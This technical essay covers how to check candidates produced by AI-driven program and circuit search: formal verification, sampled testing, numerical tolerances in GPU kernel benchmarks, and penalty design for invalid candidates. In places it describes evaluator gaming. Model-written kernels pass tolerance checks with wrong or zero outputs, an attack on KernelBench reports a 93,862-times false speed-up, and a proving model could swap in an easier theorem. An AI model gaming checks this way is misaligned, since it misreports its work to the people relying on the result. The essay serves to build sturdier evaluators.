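The synthesis verifier first simulates the circuit symbolically, tracking which parity each qubit carries after every CNOT gate, and compares the final parities with the required ones. The work for this step grows only modestly with the size of the circuit. The verifier then checks the phase on every basis state (every possible input string of 0s and 1s). Together these checks prove the circuit is exactly right, because circuits made of CNOT gates and phase rotations turn each basis state into a single basis state with a phase. A Hadamard gate would turn it into a combination of several, and the verifier would have to compare far more numbers.

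The number of basis states doubles with each extra qubit and exceeds a trillion at 40 qubits. A result from one of the competing agents suggests a way to avoid checking them all. While looking for shorter circuits, the agent found a complete criterion, which the paper proves, for when two sets of rotations by multiples of 45 degrees have the same effect. The criterion compares one sum for every set of one, two or three qubits, which makes 10,700 comparisons at 40 qubits. The challenge's verifier does not use this criterion, but a verifier for larger circuits could.

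### Proving that two programs agree

Classical programs usually have too many possible inputs to test them all. For example, a function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Translation validation instead compares the code before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that the change is safe for every input.

Alive2, the standard tool for the LLVM compiler, checks for refinement: whenever the original code has a defined result, the new code must give the same result and not introduce undefined behaviour. Where the original is undefined, for example because it divides by zero, the new code may do anything. Alive2 turns both versions into logical formulas, and a solver searches for an input that violates this rule. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the change is correct within the limits of the search. A correct change may still make the program slower, as *Leveraging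 Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) points out.

In *LLM-VeriOpt*, Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) used Alive2 both to train a small language model and to check its output. The model rewrites LLVM code one function at a time, and if Alive2 cannot verify the new version, the system keeps the original, so a detected error means only a missed improvement. Of 4,386 test functions, Alive2 verified the rewrites of about 90%, found a change in behaviour in 5.4%, and was inconclusive on 1.5%. The remaining outputs were not valid LLVM code. By a static estimate, the resulting code ran 2.3 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's own pass for the same job.

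Before training, 73.2% of the same model's outputs were verified, but most of those were copies of the input. Only 16.4% of its outputs were both correct and different from the original. An unchanged program always passes an equivalence check, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many outputs are copies.

The 1.5% inconclusive rate also overstates how well Alive2 handles arbitrary code, because Fang and colleagues built the test set from functions on which Alive2 had already verified LLVM's own optimisation, and they left out long functions. They also found a couple of cases where Alive2 gave the wrong answer, probably because of how it handles loops.

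Loops are difficult to verify because Alive2 unrolls them a fixed number of times and does not check later iterations. An earlier system, LLM-Vectorizer, used a model to rewrite loops to process several values at once, and Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs. Some of the others were wrong, but some may have been correct rewrites that Alive2 could not prove. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes symbolic verification's coverage as limited and unreliable, and proposes that the compiler and the runtime share the checking.

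Some arithmetic is also hard for Alive2 to verify. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, tried to use Alive2 to prove that (x / y) · y is never greater than x when the division rounds down. For 32-bit unsigned integers, it ran for two hours without finishing. The solver translates arithmetic into circuits of individual bits, which hides the algebra that makes the fact obvious. Alive2 also proves a rule for only one integer size at a time.

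Liao and colleagues' system, Trivet, has a language model write a proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Trivet proved all 60 valid loop-free changes in the test, half of them for every permitted integer size at once. Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 it could attempt, but that success rate isn't typical because Liao and colleagues deliberately made half of the 30 hard for solvers. Alive2 took less than a second on each of the easy ones, while Trivet averaged more than 11 minutes per proof. At that average, checking the 320 candidates of a run like ShinkaEvolve's one after another would take about 61 hours. Trivet also covers only integer code, with very limited support for loops.

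Nobody has to trust the model that writes the proof, but the system does have to check that the model proved the original statement. Trivet rejects a proof if the model has changed the theorem or either version of the code, added an assumption, or marked an unproved step as done. Without these rules, a model could prove an easier statement than the one it was given.

Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to larger rewrites in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*. An agent writes a faster function and a Lean proof that it gives the same result as the original on every input. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. Agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of 189 functions, though the median speed-up across all the functions was only 1.12 times. Some rewrites changed the whole algorithm, for example by storing intermediate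 results that the original kept recomputing.

For existing software, the guarantee doesn't cover the initial translation into Lean. Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 applications from C, C++, Go and Rust, then tested the translations by running both versions on the same inputs. The proofs only connect the new Lean code to this translated code. They also leave out input and output and calls to outside libraries, and they require exact equality, which would rule out many useful changes to floating-point code where a small error is acceptable.

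### Searching only among valid programs

Some searches can avoid most invalid candidates by using only changes that preserve correctness. The best encodings in Crichigno and Flammia's challenge came from such a search. Its basic move, a Clifford transvection, takes any Pauli string P, finds the strings in the encoding that anticommute with P, and multiplies only those by P.

This move cannot make a valid encoding invalid, because every pair of strings still anticommutes afterwards, whatever P is. Multiplying a string by P changes whether it commutes with another string only if that other string anticommutes with P. If just one string of a pair anticommutes with P, the move multiplies that string by P, and the pair still anticommutes. If both do, the move multiplies both by P, and the two effects cancel. On a 3 × 3 lattice, one such move lowered the total weight of an encoding from 261 to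 247.

Restricting a search to safe moves often puts good solutions out of reach. Earlier submissions only changed which particle site went with which strings. Those changes are safe, as transvections are, but they reach only a small part of the possible encodings, and the lowest total they achieved on the 15 × 15 lattice was 11,716. Transvections can reach every valid encoding, and submissions that added them brought the total down to 10,749. The search was still hard, and on the 13 × 13 lattice an exhaustive scan of all two-qubit moves from one good encoding found only one improvement. The frozen verifier still checks every final encoding because the code that makes the moves could have a bug.

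Fisher and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. A fixed algorithm supplies changes that preserve the circuit's function, and the language model writes only the program that decides which changes to try. A separate evaluator checks the result. The program can still fail even though each change preserves the circuit's function, and in one run 71 of 357 completed evaluations returned no valid circuit.

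### How far Magellan's guarantee reaches

Magellan's search for a better inlining rule relies on LLVM to guarantee validity, since LLVM checks that it can legally replace a call with the function's code before it uses the evolved rule to decide whether to do so.

Chen and colleagues tried two versions of this search. In one, the rule could use only 38 predefined measurements of the program, such as how many places call a function. After a day and a half, it had made the compiled program 4.27% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. In the other, the rule could use LLVM's interfaces to examine any part of the program. This version improved more slowly at first but reached 5.23%. Both versions have the legality check, so the difference shows how much size reduction is lost by limiting the rule's information, not how much is lost by guaranteeing legality. The guarantee has a limitation that this comparison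 cannot measure, because a rule that only answers yes or no can never produce a new optimisation. Ye and colleagues make the same objection to every optimiser built from a fixed set of transformations, and it is one of their reasons for having agents write new code and prove it correct.

Chen and colleagues say that the compiler's output is "always correct" for any inlining rule that builds. This assumes that the rule only decides whether to inline a call and doesn't change the program itself. In the freer version, the rule receives a reference to the actual call inside the program, which C++ code could use to alter the program. Chen and colleagues report no case of this, but a read-only interface would be safer. The claim also assumes that the rest of LLVM is correct. Fang and colleagues note that one of LLVM's standard optimisation passes quite often produces code that Alive2 can prove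 wrong. A new inlining rule gives such passes different code to work on, so it might trigger bugs that the old rule avoided.

The claim also covers only inlining, and Chen and colleagues give no such guarantee for the three other problems Magellan was used on. One is register allocation, where the evolved rule sets the order in which the compiler handles a program's values. A bad order should only make the program slower, so a similar argument might hold. The other two come from XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs, and in both the evolved code builds the solution itself. In the first, it selects a set of operations that must be complete and free of cycles. In the second, it must divide a model's work among several processors without exceeding a memory limit. A faulty candidate can break these rules, so the evaluator has to check every solution.

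## Testing correctness on samples when it cannot be checked exactly

Most programs are too complicated for exact checks or proofs, so the evaluator runs the candidate on a sample of inputs and checks the results. If there is a trusted older version, it can run both on the same inputs and compare the outputs (differential testing). A pass means the candidate was right on those inputs. It is evidence about other inputs only if the tests resemble them, and even then it only gives a likely upper limit on how often the candidate is wrong.

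Many wrong programs pass tests on sample inputs. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examined 6,988 AI-written CUDA kernels that differential testing had marked as correct and found bugs in 600 of them.

### The chance that a wrong program passes

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs. A randomly chosen input misses the fault with probability 1 − ε, so N independently chosen inputs all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. Repeating the test with N new inputs each time until the program passes takes 1/(1 − ε)ᴺ attempts on average.

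| Inputs on which the program is wrong | Chance of passing 5 tests | Chance of passing 9,024 tests | Average attempts to pass 9,024 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.95% | 41% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| 1% | 95% | about 1 in 2¹³¹ | more than 2¹²⁸ |

Under the same formula, a program with an error rate of 3/N has only about a 5% chance of passing all N tests, so a program that passes probably has a lower error rate. For 9,024 tests, 3/N is 0.033%.

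This rule assumes that the program is tested once. A search tests many candidates, and a fault that one candidate inherits from another has a new chance to go undetected each time the evaluator draws new inputs. If a fault affects 0.1% of inputs and the evaluator runs 5,000 random tests on each candidate, a candidate with the fault has a 0.67% chance of passing. If 320 candidates share the fault, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9933³²⁰, or 88%.

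### ECDSA.Fail

Participants in the ECDSA.Fail contest were shrinking a circuit that adds two points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses. There are about 2⁵¹² possible pairs of points, too many to test them all, so the contest tested a sample. Participants deliberately redrew that sample.

The evaluator computes a hash of the submitted circuit and expands it into 9,024 test inputs. This means there is no fixed list of tests to tune a circuit to, and anyone can reproduce the result. The circuit has to pass three checks on every input:

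- The output is the correct sum.
- Every scratch qubit ends at 0. Otherwise it may stay entangled with the output.
- The circuit leaves no unwanted phase behind.

The last two checks matter because the circuit is part of Shor's algorithm, which relies on interference between many inputs processed at once. Leftover entanglement or phases would spoil that interference even if every sum were correct.

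The score is the largest number of qubits in use at one time, multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed, which are three-qubit gates that require many resources on error-corrected machines. By 26 July 2026, participants had cut the qubits from 2,715 to 1,151 and the Toffoli gates from about 3.96 million to 1.30 million, which reduced the score by 86.1%.

Some of the savings came from making the circuit wrong on a small fraction of inputs. For example, the circuit divides with a version of Euclid's algorithm that runs for a fixed number of steps. *ECDSA.Fail* reports that 258 steps were too few for 0.028% of inputs, and 261 steps were too few for 0.0029%. Using 258 steps instead of 261 saves gates, and by the formula above, a circuit with no other faults would still pass after about 13 draws on average.

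Participants can easily get a new set of tests. The circuit ends with 96 operations that encode a 48-bit number and cancel out in pairs. Changing the number changes the hash, and therefore the tests, but not the circuit's function or gate count. Participants searched for a number that produced tests on which their circuit made no errors.

The best circuit on 26 July made no errors on its 9,024 contest inputs. On 100,000 inputs chosen independently of its hash, it failed 0.192% of the time, about six times the upper limit on the error rate that a single clean pass would suggest. A circuit with this error rate would need about 34 million random draws of 9,024 inputs on average to pass once, so it would almost certainly have failed a single draw.

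There is a good case for accepting such circuits. The rules allowed approximation, and earlier circuits by Google researchers and by Schrottenloher were approximate too. Anyone running Shor's algorithm can check the key it returns and run it again if the key is wrong, so a small error rate adds few extra runs. To measure the effect of these reruns, *ECDSA.Fail* re-evaluated 42 accepted circuits on the same 50,000 pseudorandom inputs and divided each score by the circuit's success rate. The adjusted scores stayed close to the originals. The best circuit's error rate of 0.192% raises its score only from 1.496 billion to 1.499 billion.

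But Schrottenloher reported an error rate of at most about 0.01%, and the best contest circuit errs roughly 19 times as often. A full attack would need 28 such additions, so with the contest circuit the chance of at least one error would be about 5%. When *ECDSA.Fail* estimated the resources needed for a full attack this way, some of the apparent improvements shrank or reversed. The estimate is rough because it counts only wrong sums, not faulty scratch qubits or phases, and assumes that errors on individual inputs carry over to a real quantum run.

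Choosing the test inputs can also lower the measured Toffoli count, as the paper's limitations section acknowledges. The evaluator averages the count over the same 9,024 inputs, so a favourable draw of inputs can improve the score of an unchanged circuit. Of 400 accepted code changes, 19 consisted mainly of a new draw. An average over so many inputs probably varies little between draws, so this can't explain much of the 86.1% reduction. The circuits do use far fewer Toffoli gates, but the acceptance test did not measure how often they are wrong.

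An evaluator could prevent this by choosing the random seed after the circuit arrives, so that every new draw requires another submission. More tests would also help. Doubling the number to 18,048 would double the evaluator's work but square the average number of draws needed, from 34 million to more than 10¹⁵. If some errors are acceptable, the evaluator could instead measure the error rate on independent inputs and include it in the score.

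### Why numerical code needs a tolerance

Two correct numerical programs can give different answers. A computer stores a floating-point number with limited precision and rounds after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, the standard 16-bit format rounds 2,049 to 2,048, so (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 gives 0, but (2,048 − 2,048) + 1 gives 1. A fast GPU kernel often adds numbers in a different order from the reference, so the evaluator cannot require identical outputs.

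Instead, it usually accepts an output if

|output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol a relative one. KernelBench's original check set both to 0.01. That sounds strict, but it depends on the size of the correct values. The outputs of softmax add up to 1, so a longer list of numbers generally has smaller outputs. A broken kernel that always returns zeros would fare like this:

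| Input to softmax | Largest correct output | Allowed error | Error of the all-zero kernel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equal numbers | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.1 | Rejected |
| 1,000 equal numbers | 0.001 | 0.01001 | 0.001 | Accepted |
| 999 zeros and one 20 | about 1 | about 0.02 | about 1 | Rejected |

The last row shows how a well-chosen input can expose the fault without any change to the tolerance.

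*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found this weakness in KernelBench. One of its tasks applies softmax to 393,216 numbers. The correct outputs average 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes every trial.

A tighter tolerance can still accept wrong outputs when the correct values are much smaller than the tolerance. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that overflowed and returned wrong values. The kernel ended in a softmax with 16,384 outputs, where correct values are typically about 0.00006. Both tolerances were 0.001, so the wrong values passed as correct, with a reported speed-up of 104 times.

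A fault can also change the output by less than the rounding error that a test must allow in a correct kernel. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a normalisation kernel that adds a small constant where it should subtract it. On typical inputs, the resulting error is within the necessary tolerance. Vu and Tan found the bug by computing an exact algebraic formula for each output and comparing it with the reference's formula. Of the 82 bugs they found in GPU libraries, tolerances hid six in this way. An input with almost no variation might expose the wrong constant, but rounding errors can also grow on such inputs.

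### Setting the tolerance

Developers usually choose tolerances by hand. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, studied the histories of 11 GPU libraries and estimated that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One test in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, allowed errors of 0.5 and checked only a small part of the output, and it missed a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory.

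Tightening every tolerance would reject correct kernels. Even with PyTorch's default tolerances, 24% of the correct runs that Shi tested from one library were rejected, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case, the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a high-precision calculation gave 0.00146491, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158. Computing the reference in higher precision avoids this particular mistake.

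Different inputs to the same kernel can need different tolerances. For one normalisation kernel, a tolerance of 0.00625 was enough on ordinary random inputs, but some nearly degenerate inputs needed 0.125. A fixed tolerance that accepts correct kernels on both must be at least 20 times looser than the ordinary inputs need.

Shi's tool, numoracle, uses the input and a description of where the kernel may round to calculate a separate error limit for each output. On one GPU it caught 116 of 124 deliberately introduced faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels. Someone has to write the description for each operation, which includes deciding how much precision a candidate may give up for speed.

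A simpler method is to run a correct kernel many times and base the tolerance on the errors it makes. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) uses 1.5 times the error that 95% of those runs stay below. This raised detection of faulty runs from 73.2% to 82.4%, but it rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, whereas the old tolerances rejected none.

Checking only the final output of a long calculation can miss an error, because later steps may shrink it. When Du and colleagues planted faults in an implementation of VGG-19, an image-recognition network, 90% went undetected, though some of these may have been harmless. *MKEvolve* (2026) splits a large kernel into parts and checks each intermediate result with its own tolerance, so the evaluator can catch an error before later steps hide it. Candidates must then expose those intermediate results, which rules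 out some ways of merging steps for speed.

### Choosing test inputs

KernelBench draws many of its inputs uniformly between 0 and 1. Neural networks often use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every number that reaches it is positive, a kernel that leaves ReLU out still gives the right answer. For that input distribution ε is zero, so testing with more random seeds cannot expose the missing ReLU.

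New seeds help catch a candidate that stores the answers to known tests. The evaluator should choose the seeds where the candidate cannot access them, and should not simply retest a candidate that fails.

To measure how much the choice of inputs matters, Du and colleagues made small changes to working kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and kept the 7,384 faulty versions that at least one valid input could expose. The benchmark's usual five random inputs missed 16.9% of them. The miss rate was 8.7% for arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, 22.9% for faults at the edges of the data, and 78.6% for faults that reduced precision.

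Du and colleagues found that two well-chosen test inputs caught more faults than five random ones. They chose the inputs using half the faults and tested them on the other half, where the two chosen inputs caught 94.8% and the five random inputs caught 82.9%. For most tasks, the best pair was one ordinary random input and one aimed at a likely weakness. The random input helps because when an input is mostly zeros, code that reads the wrong index often gets another zero, which hides the error.

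Whether a test catches a mistake also depends on the input sizes. A GPU kernel usually processes data in blocks, and a mistake in handling a partly filled last block has no effect if every block is full. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives the example of a softmax kernel that fills unused positions with 0 instead of minus infinity. Since e⁰ = 1, each unused position adds 1 to the sum that softmax divides by, so the kernel is correct for rows of 256 numbers but wrong for rows of 3.

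Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026) compares seven ways of choosing inputs on 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels. Awkward input sizes detected 78% of the faults without rejecting any correct kernel. Extreme values detected 99% but had a false-alarm rate of 94%, because they included infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), and the checker treated any NaN in the output as an error even when it was the right answer. Sarkar planted the faults, so the percentages may not apply to the mistakes a language model makes.

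Comparing the positions of NaNs and infinities with those in the reference avoids these false alarms. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) did this in an audit of 2,638 model-written kernels that another system had accepted. It also tested zeros, very large and very small values, and different input sizes, and found that 39.5% of the kernels failed whatever the tolerance.

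Most of those failures concern inputs that many users would never supply. In 868 of the 1,043 failing kernels, the output had an ordinary number where the reference had a NaN or infinity, or showed a similar mismatch. Without the check for these mismatches, the failure rate falls to 8.7%. The check still matters for kernels used to train neural networks, where a NaN is often the first sign that a calculation has gone wrong.

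Test inputs can also be so extreme that a correct kernel fails. Du and colleagues added up 4,096 terms of mixed sign and found that a correct kernel failed once they made the inputs more than about 300 times larger. The large terms nearly cancelled, which left a small result with a large rounding error. An evaluator can avoid this by first running a known correct kernel on each proposed test and dropping any test that the kernel fails. For two of KernelBench's whole-network tasks, the official reference differed from a higher-precision version of itself by more than the benchmark's tolerance, so passing or failing those tasks is weak evidence of whether a kernel is correct.

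### Repeating runs and checking memory

Running a kernel several times on the same input can expose faults that a tolerance check misses. The output of Wafer's overflowing kernel changed from run to run, although each output was within tolerance. Wafer now compares repeated outputs bit for bit. Shah and Shrestha do the same with five runs, and 4.9% of the kernels they could test this way failed that check or returned memory that a later call would overwrite.

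A bit-for-bit comparison can also reject good kernels, because some add numbers in whatever order the GPU's threads finish, so their results can vary slightly between runs. Whoever writes the evaluator must decide whether to allow this variation. The comparison also misses errors caused by leftover values in memory if those values stay the same between runs. Vu and Tan found a kernel that added its results to a block of memory without first setting the block to zero. Such memory often contains zeros during testing, and then every run gives the correct answer. Filling the memory with different random values before each run would expose the fault.

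Other faults leave the output correct but damage data elsewhere. One kernel that Vu and Tan examined wrote past the end of its output when the length was not a multiple of the block size. An evaluator can detect many such writes by placing known values on either side of the output and checking that they have not changed.

Even with these precautions, tests can miss bugs that appear only at a single exact value. Vu and Tan found a kernel that should set a number to zero if it equals a threshold (0.5 by default) but leaves it unchanged. Random inputs almost never contain exactly 0.5, so the test has to include it on purpose. By Vu and Tan's count, even an ideal differential tester could have found only 47 of their 82 bugs.

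## Scoring invalid candidates

The score of a candidate that fails the validity check determines whether the search drops it, tries to repair it or, in the worst case, prefers it to correct programs. Evaluators can do any of the following, and many combine several:

- Discard the candidate, so that it cannot become a parent.
- Give every invalid candidate the same very low score, such as −10,000.
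- Measure its performance anyway and subtract a fixed weight times the amount of failure.
- Give partial credit for the share of tests it passes.
- Rank every valid candidate above every invalid one, and compare invalid candidates with each other only by how badly they fail.

### When a weighted penalty fails

Suppose the score is the measured speed-up minus w times the share of tests failed. A correct candidate with a speed-up of 1.4 scores 1.4. A faulty candidate that skips some of the work has a speed-up of 20 and fails a tenth of the tests, so it scores 20 − 0.1w. The correct candidate ranks higher only if 20 − 0.1w < 1.4, which requires w > 186.

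In general, the weight must exceed the difference in speed-up divided by the share of tests failed. Larger false speed-ups and rarer failures both raise it:

| Speed-up of the faulty candidate | Share of tests it fails | Weight needed to rank it below 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | more than 186 |
| 20 | 1% | more than 1,860 |
| 1,000 | 10% | more than 9,986 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | more than 998,600 |

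A program that skips nearly all its work can have an almost unlimited measured speed-up, so no fixed weight is always safe.

A fixed weight can work if the performance term is bounded. Suppose the evaluator instead minimises running time, measured as a fraction of the seed program's time. Skipping work can bring that fraction close to 0 but not below it, so a faulty candidate can gain at most 1 over a correct program that is as fast as the seed. With 1,000 tests, the smallest nonzero failure rate is 0.001, so any weight above 1,000 outweighs the gain. This assumes that candidates cannot tamper with the timer. With such a weight, the penalty no longer trades speed against correctness, because every correct program at least as fast as the seed beats every faulty one. A rule that ranks correct programs above faulty ones would do the same more simply.

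### Constraints in evolutionary search

The same choice arose in evolutionary algorithms long before language models wrote the candidates. Michalewicz's *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods* calls discarding every invalid candidate the "death penalty". This works reasonably well when valid solutions make up a fair share of the search space. When they are rare, the first population may contain none, and the search has nothing to build on. Discarding invalid candidates can also prevent the search from reaching a good solution that is most easily reached through them. Course slides from Czech Technical University (2012) describe a version that keeps generating candidates until one is valid, and suggest that giving invalid candidates a very bad score may work better in practice.

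Weighted penalties were the usual alternative to discarding invalid solutions, and they were hard to tune. One method that Michalewicz reviews sets a separate weight for each level of violation of each constraint, which requires 45 parameters for five constraints with four levels each. With moderate weights, a search could settle on an invalid solution that scored better than the valid ones. Very large weights had effectively the same result as discarding every invalid solution.

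Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, avoided weights by comparing two candidates at a time:

1. A valid candidate beats an invalid one.
2. Of two valid candidates, the one with the better objective wins.
3. Of two invalid candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

No comparison uses both performance and violation, so nobody has to decide how to trade one against the other. The evaluator also doesn't have to measure the speed of invalid programs. The principle that any valid solution beats any invalid one is older, and Michalewicz credits its use to Powell and Skolnick in 1993.

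Deb showed the trouble with penalty weights using a standard engineering problem, designing a welded beam at the lowest cost. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each of several weights. With a weight of 1, 13 of the runs never found a valid design. With large weights, every run found one, but in most runs the best design was still more than 50% worse than the known optimum, because the first valid design had such an advantage that its descendants took over the population.

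Deb's rules alone don't solve this second problem. His algorithm chose parents by comparing solutions in pairs, so only the order of the scores mattered, and a very large weight produces almost the same order as the three rules. Deb therefore added a method that keeps the valid solutions different from one another. A code search that ranks valid programs above invalid ones also needs a way to keep its valid programs varied, such as AlphaEvolve's islands. Otherwise, all later programs may descend from the first one that passes.

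### Google Cloud's advice for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's documentation for AlphaEvolve recommends several of these designs. For programs that don't compile or that break a security rule, *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises a score of −10,000 or −100,000, while *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* suggests −10¹². The exact score makes little difference because AlphaEvolve ignores programs with such low scores.

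The advice is to give partial credit to programs that run but fail some tests. A program that passes four of five tests should get 0.8, because AlphaEvolve ignores programs for which the evaluator returns no score. For hard constraints, Google Cloud likewise recommends soft penalties that depend on how close a program comes to satisfying them.

Yet Google Cloud itself warns that a search may ignore soft penalties. It recommends increasing the penalty weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that incur the penalty are invalid regardless of score. A larger weight only means that a candidate needs a larger false speed-up to win. The added statement may change what the model proposes, but it doesn't affect selection, so a candidate that breaks the rule can still win.

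The low score given to an invalid candidate has to replace its measured performance. If the evaluator adds the two instead, even −10,000 is unsafe. Zhong and colleagues found an attack on KernelBench that produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times, which would still score 83,862 after the penalty.

Partial credit can cause a subtler error if it is scored on the same scale as speed-up. A faulty program that passes 80% of its tests would score 0.8 and outrank a correct program that runs at 0.75 times the baseline's speed. The first correct versions are often slow, so this could happen early in a search.

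These problems disappear if speed counts only after a program has passed every test, which is also the order of the stages in Google Cloud's architecture. One scale that does this is:

| Candidate | Score |
|---|---|
| Does not compile, or contains forbidden code | −10,000 |
| Runs and passes a share p of the tests, with p below 1 | p − 1, which lies between −1 and 0 |
| Passes every test | its speed-up, which is always above 0 |

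The faulty candidate with a speed-up of 20 now gets −0.1, and the slow correct one gets 0.75. This scoring follows Deb's rules, keeps the partial credit that Google Cloud wants, and needs no weight.

### How much the size of the penalty matters

If a search chooses parents by rank, scoring invalid candidates at −10 or −10¹² has the same effect, provided both are below every valid score. The size of the penalty matters when the method averages scores or uses the differences between them.

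*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (Gai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives invalid candidates fixed negative scores and averages them with the scores of valid ones. Its system, KernelPro, arranges GPU kernels in a tree in which each kernel is a revision of the one above it. A correct kernel gets the natural logarithm of its speed-up, a kernel with wrong output gets −2, and one that crashes or does not compile gets −3. To decide where to continue, the search adds each branch's average score to a bonus that is larger for branches it has seldom tried.

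Suppose the search has tried one branch four times and found one correct kernel with a speed-up of 4 and three wrong ones. The branch's average score is (1.39 − 6)/4, or −1.15. The search has tried another branch 96 times and found only correct kernels with no speed-up, so that branch averages 0. KernelPro's formula adds bonuses of 1.52 and 0.31 respectively, which brings the totals to 0.36 and 0.31, so the search returns to the branch with the fast kernel. If each wrong kernel scored −10,000, that branch would average about −7,500 and the search would in practice never visit it again.

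A mild penalty can also rank a wrong kernel above a correct but very slow one. A correct kernel eight times slower than the reference scores −2.08, slightly less than a wrong one. Gai and colleagues intended the penalty to keep almost-correct kernels from dominating correct ones, and it does so except when the correct kernels are this slow.

Reinforcement learning can be still more sensitive. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several candidates for the same task and turns each reward into an advantage:

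advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes candidates with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Here is a group with three valid candidates, whose rewards are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and one invalid candidate:

| Reward of the invalid candidate | Advantages of the valid three | Advantage of the invalid one |
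|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19, 0.56, 0.93 | −1.67 |
| −1 | 0.36, 0.57, 0.78 | −1.71 |
| −10,000 | 0.577, 0.577, 0.577 | −1.73 |

The larger penalty barely lowers the invalid candidate's advantage, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. But it removes nearly all the difference between the valid candidates' advantages. The model still learns to write correct programs, but from any group with a failure it learns almost nothing about which correct program is fastest. With a penalty of −10¹² and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the three valid candidates' advantages would be exactly equal.

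Some variants leave out the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the valid candidates keep their original differences of 0.2, but each has an advantage of about 2,500, and the invalid one has about −7,500. The difference in speed is again negligible by comparison, and the training step may also be far too large.

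Google Cloud's flat penalties are therefore fine for AlphaEvolve, which does not update the model's weights, but such an evaluator would need changes before being used in a training run. With GRPO, a reward of 0 for invalid candidates is usually low enough if every valid candidate gets a clearly positive reward.

### Programs that fail on one instance

A candidate compiler or scheduling program usually runs on many instances, and the evaluator combines the results. Suppose one program is correct on all 16 instances with a speed-up of 1.4, while another has a speed-up of 1.6 on 15 of them and produces an invalid schedule on the last.

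If the evaluator leaves out the failed instance, the faulty program averages 1.6 and wins. If it scores the failure as 0, the faulty program averages 1.5 and still wins. Leaving out failures is especially harmful when lower scores are better, because failing on the instance with the highest score then lowers the average. A compiler that uses 100 gates on each of nine instances and 1,000 on a tenth averages 190, but it would average 100 if it crashed on the tenth and the evaluator left that instance out.

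With a score of −10,000 for each failure, the faulty program averages about −624, and a program with two failures would average about twice as far below zero. Averaging in a large flat penalty therefore ranks valid programs first and orders the rest by their number of failures, which suits a rank-based search. For training with GRPO, it's better to give the whole program 0 if any instance fails.

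*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) takes the strict approach. Its candidates are short programs that divide a 5G cell's capacity among several services, and the evaluator runs each one on the same 16 simulated recordings of radio conditions. A crash, a timeout or a malformed answer makes the whole candidate invalid. A valid candidate's score is the lowest of its 16 averages, one for each recording, so good results on some recordings cannot offset a bad result on another. The drawback is that an improvement on any recording but the worst does not raise the score.

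The evaluator is more lenient when a program asks for more capacity than the limit allows, and scales the request down instead of rejecting the program. Repairing small violations like this saves otherwise good candidates, but whoever uses the winning program must apply the same repair, because the program was scored with the repair applied.

### Partial credit in training

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every candidate gets the same reward, because all the advantages are 0. When a task is hard and only correct programs get any reward, most groups are like this early in training. Partial credit seems to be a remedy, because it can give two wrong programs different rewards.

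*RubriQ* (Guo and Pan, 2026) compared reward designs by training a 7-billion-parameter model to write quantum circuits for 34 targets. Fidelity measures how closely a circuit's effect matches the target, with 1 being a perfect match, and a circuit was valid if its fidelity was at least 0.99. Three of the designs rewarded only valid circuits. One gave them all the same reward, one gave more to circuits with few T gates, and one combined five scores, including fidelity and depth. Another design used the same five scores but also gave invalid circuits the fidelity part, worth up to 0.4.

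With the three strict designs, the share of valid circuits rose from 7% to 91% in the runs that completed 1,000 steps. With partial credit, it stopped at 76–77%.

The difference came from five targets, each simulating a short time step in a chain of interacting spins (the Heisenberg model). The model trained with partial credit settled on circuits with a median fidelity of 0.958, and its best reached 0.988. Guo and Pan call this the near-miss trap. The reward ranked valid circuits first, since they earned between 0.66 and 0.85 while a fidelity of 0.958 earned about 0.38, but it could only affect circuits that the model wrote. In a group without a valid circuit, the closest near miss had the highest advantage, so training made it more common and reduced the variety of the model's attempts. Two runs produced 128,000 candidates in total, of which only seven were valid circuits for these targets.

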